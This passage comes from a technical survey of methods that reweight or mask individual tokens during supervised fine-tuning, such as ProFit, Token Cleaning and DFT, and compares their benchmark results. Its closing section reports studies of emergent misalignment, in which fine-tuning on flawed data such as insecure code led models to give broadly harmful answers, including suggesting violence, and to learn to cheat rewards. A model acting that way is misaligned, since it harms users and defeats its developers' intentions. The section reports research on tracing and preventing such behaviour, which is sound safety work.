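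One real example is an answer about top-rated smartphones. Its thought proposes calling a function named "smart_phones_for_amazon_api_v2" with no arguments, the action line repeats the name, and the input is an empty pair of braces. The method labels "Thought", "Action", "I should call" and "This API" as boilerplate. Within the function name, it labels only "smart_phones" as reasoning, probably because "amazon_api_v2" is common in other names. It labels the entire repeated name on the action line as boilerplate.

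This last label results from exchanging whole answers. Each answer is still internally consistent, so the copy can learn to repeat the function name from the thought. But the action line is the part the software executes, so replacing the name there would call a different function. The name is therefore clearly a content token under the substitution test from the first section.

The comparison is also uneven because the original model has had no training on these answers, so $LD$ includes whatever the copy learned about the dataset. A token that depends on the question can therefore be classed as boilerplate if the original model predicted some other format at that point. If both models predicted the format equally well, $LD$ would measure how much the question helps to predict a token once the preceding text is known, which statisticians call pointwise mutual information. A second copy,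 tuned on the same examples with the right questions, would make a cleaner comparison.

The labels are hard to check because people disagree about many of them, such as whether "should call" is a decision or a stock phrase. Ye and colleagues therefore tested only format tokens that regular expressions (fixed search patterns) can identify. The method mislabeled 0.82% of these in ToolBench and 2.62% in APIGen, its two tool-use datasets. However, a method that labeled every token as boilerplate would make no errors on this test, so the test doesn't measure how many reasoning tokens the method misses.

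They also describe two kinds of failure. The copy may memorize some of the shuffled answers, which makes their reasoning tokens look like boilerplate. Also, GPT-3.5 wrote ToolBench's answers, and some contain mistakes, such as calls to functions that don't exist. The method may label these mistakes as reasoning, and training then emphasizes them.

### Giving more weight to the harder group

Once the tokens have labels, Ye and colleagues compute the average loss of each group within an answer, $\bar{L}_r$ for reasoning and $\bar{L}_b$ for boilerplate. A softmax turns the two averages into weights:

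$$\omega_r = \frac{e^{\bar{L}_r/\tau}}{e^{\bar{L}_r/\tau} + e^{\bar{L}_b/\tau}}, \qquad \omega_b = 1 - \omega_r$$

The loss for the answer is $\omega_r$ times the summed loss of its reasoning tokens plus $\omega_b$ times that of its boilerplate tokens. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly a difference between the two groups' average losses affects the weights. With average losses of 0.8 for reasoning and 0.2 for boilerplate and a temperature of 1, the reasoning weight is about 0.65 and the boilerplate weight about 0.35. If the answer has 40 reasoning tokens and 60 boilerplate tokens, these weights raise reasoning's share of the loss from 73% in ordinary SFT to 83%.

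The group with the higher loss gets the higher weight. Reasoning tokens usually have the higher loss. If the gap closes during training, the weights move back toward one half. The formula in the 2024 version used each group's total loss instead of its average, which would also favor the group with more tokens.

The best results came from temperatures between 2 and 5. For the losses above, these temperatures give a reasoning token only 13% to 35% more weight than a boilerplate token, so the method works best as a mild correction. All boilerplate keeps a substantial weight, and the model still learns the format tool calls need.

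### Results on tool use

The main experiments used two 8-billion-parameter models from 2024. The scores are averages over four tool-use benchmarks.

| Sorting and weighting | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SFT) | 52.5 | 55.4 |
| Shuffling, softmax weights | 59.3 | 60.0 |
| Shuffling, fixed weights | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| Regular expressions, softmax weights | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| Regular expressions, fixed weights | 44.5 | 49.3 |

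Replacing the softmax with fixed weights preserves most of the gain for LLaMA3-8B and almost half of it for LLaMA3.1-8B. The sorting method matters more, since both models do worse than with ordinary SFT when regular expressions are used to sort the tokens. This happens even though the regular expressions identify format tokens accurately enough to serve as the ground truth for evaluating the shuffling method.

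Ye and colleagues explain that regular expressions miss the stock phrases, which then count as reasoning and get extra weight. Another possibility is that the remaining boilerplate group has a very low average loss because it contains only labels and punctuation. The softmax would then reduce its weight further, and the model might learn the format less well. On BFCL, which checks the syntax and arguments of function calls, sorting by regular expressions lowered LLaMA3.1-8B's score from 89.3 to 80.3. That fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

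Nexus, a benchmark of nested function calls, accounts for half of the improvement from shuffling with LLaMA3-8B and two thirds with LLaMA3.1-8B. In one Nexus problem, the model must answer a request for nearby restaurants with only a function call. The ordinary SFT model adds an explanation in the style of its training data, and it enters the words "my location" where it should call another function to find the location. The reweighted model writes the correct nested call, avoiding both the formatting error and the reasoning error. The Nexus scores don't show which kind of error matters more.

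Smaller models improved less, from 51.5 to 53.0 for LLaMA3.2-3B and from 51.9 to 52.3 for Qwen1.5-4B. With ordinary SFT, LLaMA3.2-3B scored only one point below LLaMA3-8B, so the larger model's baseline may have been unusually weak, which would exaggerate the 6.8-point gain.

About three quarters of the training examples were general conversations, whose tokens the method did not sort. The two weights add up to 1, so a tool-use token counts for about half as much as in ordinary SFT. Unless Ye and colleagues rescaled the loss, their method also shifted training toward general conversation, and some of the gain may come from this shift.

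### Token Cleaning

Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, brought selection by a reference model to SFT. They regard ordinary SFT as a case of mislabeled data, in which every answer token carries the label "worth learning" and some of the labels are wrong. To find the wrong ones, they measure the influence of a model update on each token. If training changes a model from $\theta$ to a better model $\theta'$, the score is

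$$\mathrm{Score}(x) = \ell(x \mid \theta) - \ell(x \mid \theta') = \log \frac{p_{\theta'}(x)}{p_{\theta}(x)}$$

with each token conditioned on the text before it. They keep the highest-scoring 60% of tokens and mask the rest. The ranking covers the whole dataset, so an answer with no high-scoring tokens drops out entirely. In their runs, the lowest score that still made the cut was between 0.0003 and 0.001, which means that the reference model gave the token a probability at most 0.1% higher in relative terms. At 60%, then, the threshold roughly separates tokens that the reference model predicts better from those that it doesn't.

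Both variants of the method start by fine-tuning the base model on all tokens of 10,000 examples from a pool of 50,000. In the fixed variant, the fine-tuned model serves as the reference for selecting tokens from the entire pool, and the base model then trains on those tokens. In the self-evolving variant, the reference model selects tokens from the next 10,000 examples and trains on them before selecting from the following 10,000. The last reference model is the final product.

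| Tokens used | LLaMA-3.2-3B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.87 | 56.70 | 54.12 |
| Random 60% | 49.43 | 56.57 | 53.64 |
| Fixed variant, 60% | 51.98 | 58.90 | 55.20 |
| Self-evolving variant, 60% | 53.00 | 59.20 | 55.00 |

These are averages over seven benchmarks. In the random control, dropping 40% of the tokens lowers the average by at most half a point, so the improvement comes from which tokens the method keeps, not how many. The fixed variant reached 51.80 with LLaMA-3.2-3B even when it kept only 30% of the tokens. Pang and colleagues report a relative improvement of 6.3% for this model, which amounts to 3.1 points.

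For LLaMA-3.1-8B, about 70% of the self-evolving variant's gain comes from TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 47.5 to 59.6. As the previous section explained, a more careful style can raise that score without adding facts. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly for both LLaMA models, and LLaMA-3.2-3B's fell further with each round of selection. Pang and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, in which the reference model's selections improve it where it is already good and make it worse where it is poor.

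They support the method with a bound on the error of the trained model. Let $\eta$ be the share of tokens that ordinary SFT mislabels, $\hat\eta$ the share still mislabeled after cleaning, $r$ the share of tokens kept, and $M$ the number of tokens. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the bound is lower after cleaning if

$$\eta - \hat\eta \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{r}} - 1\right)$$

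The answers in the pool contain about 16 million tokens. For $r = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right side of the condition is about 0.0002, so cleaning would only have to reduce the error rate by 0.02 percentage points. However, the derivation treats tokens as independent, and neighboring words in an answer are not. Nobody can measure $\eta$ either, because the true labels can't be observed.

### What the two scores measure

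The shuffling method and Token Cleaning use the same formula with opposite signs. Both compare a token's loss before and after some training. If the loss falls, the shuffling method classifies the token as boilerplate and reduces its weight, while Token Cleaning classifies it as informative and keeps it. A label such as "Action" gets easier to predict after training on either mismatched or correct answers, so the shuffling method would probably reduce its weight and Token Cleaning would probably keep it.

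Shuffling detects tokens that don't depend on the question, which include many style tokens but also some content tokens. If every answer about a medicine in a dataset ended with "this is completely safe", the copy would learn to predict the whole phrase without knowing the medicine. "Safe" would then count as boilerplate along with "completely", although it is the most important claim in the answer. Some style tokens also depend on the question. Condolences suit a message about a death but not a request for a recipe, so shuffling would tend to label them as reasoning. The method also needs boilerplate to be consistent across examples, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, and a dataset with many different friendly openers might not be repetitive enough.

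Influence detects tokens that the reference model predicts better, and the improvement may come from style or content. In Token Cleaning, about 89% of the answer tokens in the pool come from WizardLM, a dataset that ChatGPT generated. If the first 10,000 examples have a similar mix, the reference model will have learned a lot of ChatGPT's phrasing, and typical ChatGPT phrases will score high.

One experiment supports this reading. Pang and colleagues replaced the reference model for LLaMA-3.2-3B with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger aligned model with a better average on the same benchmarks (52.9 against 48.8). The fixed variant's score fell from 51.98 to 49.0, below the score from training on all tokens. They suspect that the larger model is not better on text like their training data. A model trained to answer in its own style may well assign low probability to answers worded differently,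 however capable it is.

Neither score directly separates style tokens from content tokens. The replacement test Ruan and colleagues ran on math solutions comes closer, but it requires generating new solutions for each token, whereas comparing losses takes one pass of each model over the data.

Results also depend on what happens to the tokens that a score rejects. As a baseline, Ye and colleagues adapted the method of *Rho-1* to their tool-use data, masking every token whose loss had not fallen from high to low while the reference model trained. LLaMA3-8B's average score dropped from 52.5 to 48.7. Nearly all of the damage was on StableToolBench, which tests tasks with several tool calls. The score there fell from 43.1 to 24.5, while two of the other three scores rose. Selection by a reference model had helped on general questions, but agents may need direct training on some of the tokens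 that this method masks.

### Later work

Later work measures how much a token depends on its prompt in other ways. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), on reinforcement learning for agents, uses a single model with two prompts, the agent's normal prompt and one that asks for a correction. It gives more weight to tokens whose probability changes a lot between the two. In a customer service task for a telecom company, the method gave more weight to the word "Instead", to the agent's admission that it could not perform an action for the user, and to its new plan to guide the user through that action. Here "Instead" marks the agent's change of plan, though in many sentences it would look like a style token.

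*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys later methods. One measures the model's attention to the prompt at each answer token, an approach similar to shuffling. Another applies the two-model comparison to safety by comparing a model with degraded safety to one trained for usefulness, then removing the tokens that would make the fine-tuned model less safe.

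A more basic criticism applies to all of these weights. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that a token weight of zero or more can strengthen or weaken the push toward the example's token, but can't turn it into a push away. They therefore run ordinary SFT first, store the update in a LoRA adapter and freeze it. Small added components, called gates, then set the strength $\lambda$ of the update separately for each token and each adapted part of the network:

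$$u = Wh + \lambda\,\Delta W h$$

A gate value of 0 switches the update off, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 amplifies it. On math problems, three models scored 1.9 to 6.1 points higher with this method than with one that weights each token by its probability. Training adjusts the gates to make the model's predictions more certain, which helps only if the model already favors the right answer.

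Many newer methods sort tokens by the probability or loss that the trained model itself assigns, so they need no second model. They are simpler and use less compute, but Yu and colleagues warn that a hard reasoning step can't be reliably distinguished from noise using these numbers alone.

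## Masking tokens by how likely the model finds them

The simplest method of this kind masks every answer token that the model finds unlikely. Liu and colleagues proposed it in *ProFit* because each SFT example shows only one of many acceptable answers. They first tried training on three answers per question, but this triples the work of collecting answers, and the benefit was uneven. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 34.1 to 33.5. So they kept one answer per question and looked for a way to ignore the parts that could have been worded differently.

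### Core tokens and interchangeable wording

As the first section described, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro label answer tokens as core or trivial, where trivial means interchangeable wording. They compared these labels with the probabilities Qwen3-4B-Base gave the same tokens. Core tokens clustered near a probability of 1, while trivial tokens spread over a wider range and made up most of the low-probability tokens. A hypothesis test rejected the hypothesis that both groups have the same distribution, with a p-value of one in a million.

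For a mask to work, most of the tokens below its threshold have to be trivial. That depends on how common trivial and core tokens are, as well as on how the two groups differ, but a comparison of densities usually leaves out how common they are. Suppose 15% of trivial tokens and 5% of core tokens fall below the threshold. If core tokens are four times as common as trivial ones, 57% of the masked tokens are core.

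ProFit keeps a token only if its probability exceeds a threshold $c$:

$$m_t = \mathbf{1}[p_t > c], \qquad L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_t$$

Several of the experiments use a threshold of 0.1. The probabilities come from the model being trained, so the mask changes as the model learns. A masked token can re-enter the loss if training on other tokens raises its probability above the threshold. $T$ counts all answer tokens, including masked ones, so an answer with many unlikely tokens contributes less to training. The weighted average in the first section would instead give the remaining tokens more weight.

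The theoretical argument for the mask is the bound from the first section, that the norm of a token's gradient on the parameters is at least $\gamma\,(1 - p_t)$ for some constant $\gamma$. With a threshold of 0.1, each masked token would otherwise have a gradient norm of at least $0.9\gamma$. But a large gradient only interferes with learning if it points in the wrong direction, and the bound doesn't constrain direction.

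### ProFit's results and the reversed mask

Liu and colleagues trained five base models on 2,000 general instruction examples. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of science, math and instruction following.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary SFT | ProFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.7 | 28.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.9 | 41.4 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.1 | 51.2 | 58.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 23.1 | 28.0 | 28.5 |
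| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 26.7 | 27.0 |

Qwen3-4B's 10.9-point gain comes mostly from two benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, ordinary SFT lowered the score from 82.5 to 55.4, while ProFit raised it to 87.6. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, ordinary SFT scored 31.3 and ProFit 48.9. The two methods were level on GPQA-Diamond. Much of ProFit's advantage therefore comes from avoiding the damage ordinary SFT did to this model. For OLMo and Llama, where ordinary SFT helped, the mask added half a point or less. Llama's GPQA-Diamond score fell from 23.3 to 21.4.

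As a control, Liu and colleagues reversed the mask and trained only on the tokens below the threshold. Scores were lower than with ordinary SFT at every threshold they tried. In a five-epoch run with the reversed mask, average accuracy stayed between 40% and 50%, while ordinary SFT peaked at 54.9% and ProFit reached 60.1% after the first epoch. The control shows that a model can't learn much from unlikely tokens alone. It is weaker evidence that these tokens are harmful, because a model trained only on scattered tokens gets no direct training on the text that connects them. ProFit's advantage over ordinary SFT is better evidence of harm, at least for the Qwen models.

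Liu and colleagues expect their assumption to hold mainly for reasoning and math. They note that unlikely tokens may give creative writing its variety.

### Masking unlikely tokens to limit forgetting

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) had already used nearly the same mask for a different purpose. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, they asked why models forget less when they train on answers that a model wrote. Their explanation is that such answers contain fewer tokens that the model finds unlikely. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the reference answers to a set of programming problems had an average perplexity of 4.83, compared with 1.16 for the model's own correct answers.

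If this explanation is right, masking the surprising tokens in the reference answers should work about as well. A single token with probability $p$ has perplexity $1/p$, so their threshold of 2.5 masks tokens with a probability below 0.4, which are about 20% to 24% of all tokens. They compute the mask once, before training, using the aligned model they plan to fine-tune. The table shows relative changes in score after training on one task.

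| Model and training task | Same task, SFT | Same task, masked | Other tasks, SFT | Other tasks, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, programming | −21.8% | 0.0% | −38.2% | +0.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, math | −22.8% | +7.8% | −36.7% | −2.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, programming | −2.2% | +3.2% | −34.7% | −0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, math | −17.8% | +6.4% | −14.1% | −0.3% |

The mask prevents nearly all of the forgetting. Computing it took a few minutes, while generating and filtering the model's own answers took from 12 hours to more than two days. Those answers still gave a somewhat larger gain on math (9.6% for Llama).

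However, ordinary SFT made these models worse even at the task they were training on. They apparently had little to learn from the reference answers, so any method that changes the model less will look good. Gemma's programming result shows this most clearly, since the model neither forgot nor learned anything. Wu, Tam and colleagues attribute the protection to smaller weight changes. It's hard to tell from these figures how much of the protection depends on which tokens the mask removes.

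### Continuous weights

A threshold of 0.4 treats tokens with probabilities of 0.39 and 0.41 as opposites. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which Wu and colleagues introduced in *On the Generalization of SFT*, uses the probability itself as the token weight:

$$L = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

The rule follows from the paper's view of SFT as reinforcement learning with an extra weight of $1/p$. Multiplying by $p$ cancels that weight. In the formula, sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the multiplier $p$ as a constant. Without it, the loss on a token would be $-p \log p$, which is also close to zero when $p$ is close to zero. Training would then make any token with a probability below $1/e$, or about 0.37, even less likely.

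With DFT, the gradient on the target's logit is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at a probability of 0.5. In the Canberra example from the first section, "Sure" had a probability of 0.02 and "Canberra" 0.6. DFT reduces the share of "Sure" in the total gradient from 58% to 4% and raises the share of "Canberra" from 24% to 45%.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DFT did nearly as well as ProFit for the three Qwen models, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average from 26.7 to 22.4. Most of that loss came from GPQA-Diamond, where the score fell from 23.3 to 8.4.

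Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, reduce the weight of tokens at both ends of the range. Their method, TrimSFT, measures how far the example's token is ahead of its strongest rival, using the difference between the two logits. This logit gap equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{p_t}{p_{\text{rival}}}, \qquad w_t = \exp\left(-\frac{(\Delta_t - 1.5)^2}{2 \cdot 0.8^2}\right)$$

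The weight is highest when the example's token is about 4.5 times as likely as its rival. It falls toward zero for tokens the model already predicts confidently and for tokens that are far less likely than their rival.

Jia and colleagues trained six base models on 20,000 math problems with worked solutions. TrimSFT beat ordinary SFT on all six and DFT on five. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average score on five math benchmarks was 14.6 before training, 15.5 after ordinary SFT, 29.3 after DFT and 31.8 after TrimSFT.

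They also tested each half of the rule separately on this model. Reducing the weight of only the unlikely tokens gave a score of 66.0 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 62.8 for the full rule with the same settings. Reducing the weight of only the mastered tokens gave 28.8, below the 40.0 from ordinary SFT. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reducing the weight of unlikely tokens, although the full rule did better on the hardest benchmark. Doing the opposite, with a weight of $(1-p)^2$ that emphasizes unlikely tokens, lowered the five-benchmark average to 3.3.

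### A replaceable phrase or an unknown fact

An unlikely token may be the reason for training on an example, even though these results suggest that unlikely tokens hurt training. In the first section's example, a model that gives Sydney as Australia's capital assigns "Canberra" the same low probability as "Sure". ProFit therefore masks both tokens, and DFT gives both a weight of 0.02.

Liu and colleagues found a sign of this problem in ProFit's score on GPQA-Diamond, which fell slightly as they raised the threshold but stayed above that of ordinary SFT. They suspect that the mask had begun to remove rare names and terms, which matter more in science questions than in arithmetic.

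With the shuffling method from the previous section, the pattern was the reverse of ProFit's, with higher loss on reasoning tokens than on boilerplate. The type of data probably explains most of this difference. Tool-use answers repeat a fixed format, so a model can easily predict the labels but not which function to call. In a worked math solution, the next number often follows from the line before, while the writer can phrase the explanation in many ways.

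Jia and colleagues' token counts support this account of math. In a sample of about 40,000 answer tokens, numbers made up 15% of the tokens but only 6% of the gradient in ordinary SFT. Words that connect reasoning steps made up 0.8% of the tokens and 2.6% of the gradient. TrimSFT nearly doubled the numbers' share of the gradient and cut the connecting words' share to 0.7%. So a rule based on probability shifts training from wording to calculation here, but only because the calculations are more predictable than the wording. In a dataset of names and dates, the same rule could shift training toward wording.

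### Adding entropy

Some methods also look at how the model distributes the rest of its probability. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_{t,v} \log p_{t,v}$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens and near zero when it puts almost all of it on one. It doesn't depend on which token the example contains. In the case above, entropy is high at "Sure" because the model spreads probability over many possible openers, and low at "Canberra" because it puts most of the probability on "Sydney".

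*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a token with both low probability and low entropy a confident conflict. One example is an answer that calls a ball a "truncated icosahedron". Such tokens are common in text from people or other models and rare in text the model writes itself. In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues masked the tokens in the lowest 15% on both measures, and forgetting almost disappeared.

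Their full method, EAFT, multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens, divided by its maximum, $\ln 20$. They trained three aligned models on 19,000 math answers. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ordinary SFT lowered the average on general benchmarks from 81.1 to 76.5, while EAFT lowered it only to 80.1. The math averages were almost equal, at 69.4 and 69.3. For GLM4-9B, the general average fell from 76.6 to 70.6 with ordinary SFT and to 72.7 with EAFT. In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on three other models, where EAFT slightly improved general scores and math scores were about the same as with ordinary SFT.

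Diao and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the very large gradients that confident conflicts cause. But the gradient on the logits is only modestly larger for a confident conflict than for an uncertain prediction. When the example's token has a probability of 0.02, the gradient has a length of about 1.38 if the model gives 0.97 to one rival, and a length of about 0.99 if it spreads its probability evenly over 50 tokens. DFT also fits this explanation poorly, because it gives confident conflicts almost no weight, yet in the same experiments it caused more forgetting than ordinary SFT in two of the three models. Entropy weights may help for some other reason, such as reducing total training on tokens that the model already predicts with confidence.

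EKSFT (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*) treats entropy in the opposite way. It is meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which needs varied attempts at each problem. Training the model to copy one wording where its predictions are spread over many options reduces that variety. EKSFT therefore masks the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and the 20% where the model has moved farthest from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The two groups overlap, so the mask covers about 27% of tokens. On these tokens, two extra loss terms keep entropy up and hold the model near its original predictions.

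After training on 3,000 math problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 41.7 with EKSFT and 41.0 with ordinary SFT. The gap was larger in the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts, which was 68.4% with EKSFT and 63.3% with SFT. After reinforcement learning on a further 43,000 problems, the averages were 47.4 with EKSFT and 45.8 with SFT. Qwen3-8B averaged 43.1 with EKSFT and 39.1 with SFT before reinforcement learning, and 51.1 and 48.3 after it.

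The mask may not account for all of these gains. Without the two extra loss terms, Qwen3-4B's average falls to 39.4, below ordinary SFT, although Qwen3-8B's is still above it at 41.3. A control that masked a random 10% of tokens and applied the extra loss terms to them scored 35.0 on AIME 2024, where EKSFT scored 45.7 and ordinary SFT 46.3. In Pang and colleagues' Token Cleaning experiments, randomly masking 40% of tokens lowered scores by at most half a point, so missing supervision seems unlikely to have caused such a large drop. Applying the extra loss terms to random tokens may have caused it.

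Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, combine the two measures by using ranks. $R$ is the rank of the example's token among the model's predictions. The expected rank, $\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_i i\,p_{(i)}$, where $p_{(i)}$ is the probability of the token in place $i$, shows how far down the list the model's own choices would fall on average. The weight compares the two:

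$$w = 2^{\,f(\mathbb{E}[R]) - f(R)}, \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{\log_2(x+1)}$$

A token gets extra weight if it ranks lower than expected given the model's uncertainty. The correction is mild because the weight stays between 0.5 and 2. In one of the paper's examples, an answer contains the words "umm" and "essentially" before a number. Weighting by entropy emphasizes "umm", giving unlikely tokens more weight also emphasizes "essentially", and the rank rule is meant to emphasize the number when the model predicts it wrongly.

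To test the rule, Yu and colleagues inserted noise into training text and checked the 10% of tokens that each method weighted most. Those tokens included 55% of the noise with entropy weights, 40% with probability weights and 26% with the rank rule. A random choice would include 10%, so the rank rule still selects noise more often than chance, but less often than the other two methods. They also report that the rank rule gave better results in math and programming than either measure alone.

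The next table applies all of these rules to two tokens, "Sure" and "Canberra", which each have a probability of 0.02. In the first case, the model spreads its probability evenly over 50 openers, and "Sure" ranks near the middle. In the second, the model gives "Sydney" 0.97 and one other city 0.01.

| Method | Token weight | "Sure" | "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ProFit | 1 if $p > c$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
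| High-perplexity masking | 1 if $1/p$ is at most 2.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DFT | $p$ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| TrimSFT | Highest at a logit gap of 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| EAFT | Entropy of the top 20 tokens, divided by $\ln 20$ | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| EKSFT | 0 if entropy or KL divergence is in the top 20%, otherwise 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rank rule | $2^{f(\mathbb{E}[R]) - f(R)}$ | 1.00 | 1.27 |

A rule that uses only the token's probability can't separate "Sure" from "Canberra". Entropy can, but the methods that use it favor different tokens. EAFT gives "Sure" 20 times as much weight as "Canberra", because it preserves the model's confident predictions, even false ones. EKSFT trains on "Canberra" and masks "Sure". In this example, EKSFT and the rank rule come closer to what a developer needs to correct a fact without changing the tone.

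It is easy to construct examples where these methods would fail. If the model hasn't learned the year of a treaty, it may spread its probability over many years, making entropy as high as it is for the opener, so EKSFT would mask the correct year. If earlier training taught the model to begin every answer with "Certainly", then "Sure" becomes a confident conflict, and the rank rule gives it extra weight. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over continuations, not whether those continuations mean the same thing. It also doesn't show whether the model or the training example is wrong. An example that mistakenly named Sydney would also be a confident conflict if the model gave Canberra a high probability.

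### What the model already knows

If the numbers at a single token can't settle the matter, knowing what the model has learned about the subject can still help. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested this with a family of losses:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this loss becomes the ordinary loss, $-\log p$. At $\alpha = 1$ it is $1 - p$, which has the same gradient as DFT. The gradient on the target's logit has magnitude $p^\alpha(1-p)$, which peaks at a probability of $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. Larger values of $\alpha$ therefore shift training toward tokens the model already finds likely.

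They compared subjects by the average probability that a model gave to the training answers before fine-tuning. It was 0.76 to 0.81 for math, about 0.50 for medical reasoning and about 0.01 for puzzles about words drawn in keyboard characters, which are almost absent from pretraining data. In math, both the $1-p$ loss and masking tokens with probability below 0.2 clearly beat the ordinary loss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 22.7 with the ordinary loss, 36.5 with $1-p$ and 38.2 with the mask. In medicine, the ordinary loss and $1-p$ performed nearly the same, and on the puzzles the ordinary loss did best.

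The puzzle result follows almost directly from the arithmetic. At a probability of 0.01, the gradient of the $1-p$ loss is one hundredth that of the ordinary loss. If the average probability is 0.01, at most 5% of tokens can reach 0.2, so the mask would remove nearly everything the model needs to learn.

Results for DFT can differ even within one subject. Jia and colleagues and the EKSFT study both trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on math, with opposite results. With ordinary worked solutions, SFT raised the average score by 2 points over the untrained model and DFT raised it by 11. With long reasoning traces, SFT raised it by 11 points and DFT by only 6. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the model and different benchmarks, but it suggests that down-weighting unlikely tokens works best when the model has little new to learn from the examples.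 Long reasoning traces may teach a way of working that the model doesn't yet use, whose typical words it would find unlikely at first.

Average probability is a useful check before training because it takes only one pass over the data. It can't distinguish an answer with familiar facts in an unfamiliar style from one with unfamiliar facts in a familiar style, since both could average 0.5. Many datasets also contain both kinds of answer, so no single setting will suit all of their examples.

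### Reversing a lesson

Every rule in the table above multiplies the loss by zero or a positive number. Such a weight can reduce or remove what the model learns from a token, but it can't make training on an example that begins with "Sure" leave the model less likely to output "Sure". Li and colleagues describe this limit in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*.

Li and colleagues claim this result only for the direct effect of a token's loss on its own position. Training on other tokens can still lower the probability of "Sure". Some methods also subtract the loss on tokens they classify as harmful, which amounts to a negative weight. A developer who has examples that begin with "Certainly" can also lower the probability of "Sure" by training on them with ordinary positive weights. The result matters most when the only available examples contain the unwanted behavior.

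Their alternative, SCALE, is the method from the previous section that runs ordinary SFT, freezes the update and then trains gates to scale it. They first tried a version without trained gates on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Switching off the update wherever it had made the model less certain raised the math average from 15.5 to 22.6, while switching it off wherever it had made the model more certain lowered the average to 12.6.

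Trained gates reached 37.8 on this model, compared with 32.8 for DFT. The scores were 43.6 and 37.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 36.6 and 34.7 for Qwen3-4B. The gate scores are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues tried 42 ranges for the gate values and reported the best on the same benchmarks. With the range fixed at −6 to 3, three runs on the smallest model averaged 37.8, against 32.3 for DFT. That range also produced the headline score, so the repeated runs rule out a lucky seed as the explanation but don't rule out a favorable choice of range.

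On the smallest model, 39% of the gate values were negative and 43% were above 1. When Li and colleagues set all negative values to 0 after training, the math average fell from 37.1 to 20.1. This drop probably overstates the importance of reversal, because the remaining gates had been trained to work with the negative ones. Reversal was less useful for programming. With a range of −3 to 3, removing the negative values from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gates raised its programming score from 49.8 to 52.6.

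Another control suggests that the signal used to train the gates matters more than their range. When Li and colleagues trained the gates with the ordinary SFT loss, the smallest model scored only 16.2, even though those gates could also reverse the update. Nearly all of the improvement therefore depends on training the gates to make predictions more certain. If the model is confident in a false belief, such as that Australia's capital is Sydney, this signal could strengthen the error.

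A gate also scales everything that one part of the update contributes at a position. If that part makes the model both more accurate and more overconfident in tone, a single gate value can't keep the accuracy while reversing the overconfidence.

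## Tracing broad misbehavior to single training tokens

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning may show which training tokens taught it behavior its developers didn't intend. Researchers have tried this on emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. They found that masking the right tokens nearly eliminates the behavior. It is less clear whether those tokens carry the tone of the training answers or their false content.

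### Broad effects of narrow data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and discovered that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Other teams have since produced the same effect with bad medical and financial advice, rewards that a model learns to cheat, and even number strings written by another model.

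A loss of refusals doesn't explain the broad misbehavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o without training to refuse became misaligned to a similar degree after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. Some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona the model already had, while others emphasize the intent the data implies or the training process itself. One result from Betley and colleagues favors intent. The same insecure code caused much less misalignment when the request presented it as teaching material, so what a model learns from an answer depends partly on the prompt.

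Most studies use the same short test. The model answers eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

### Scoring tokens with an adapter

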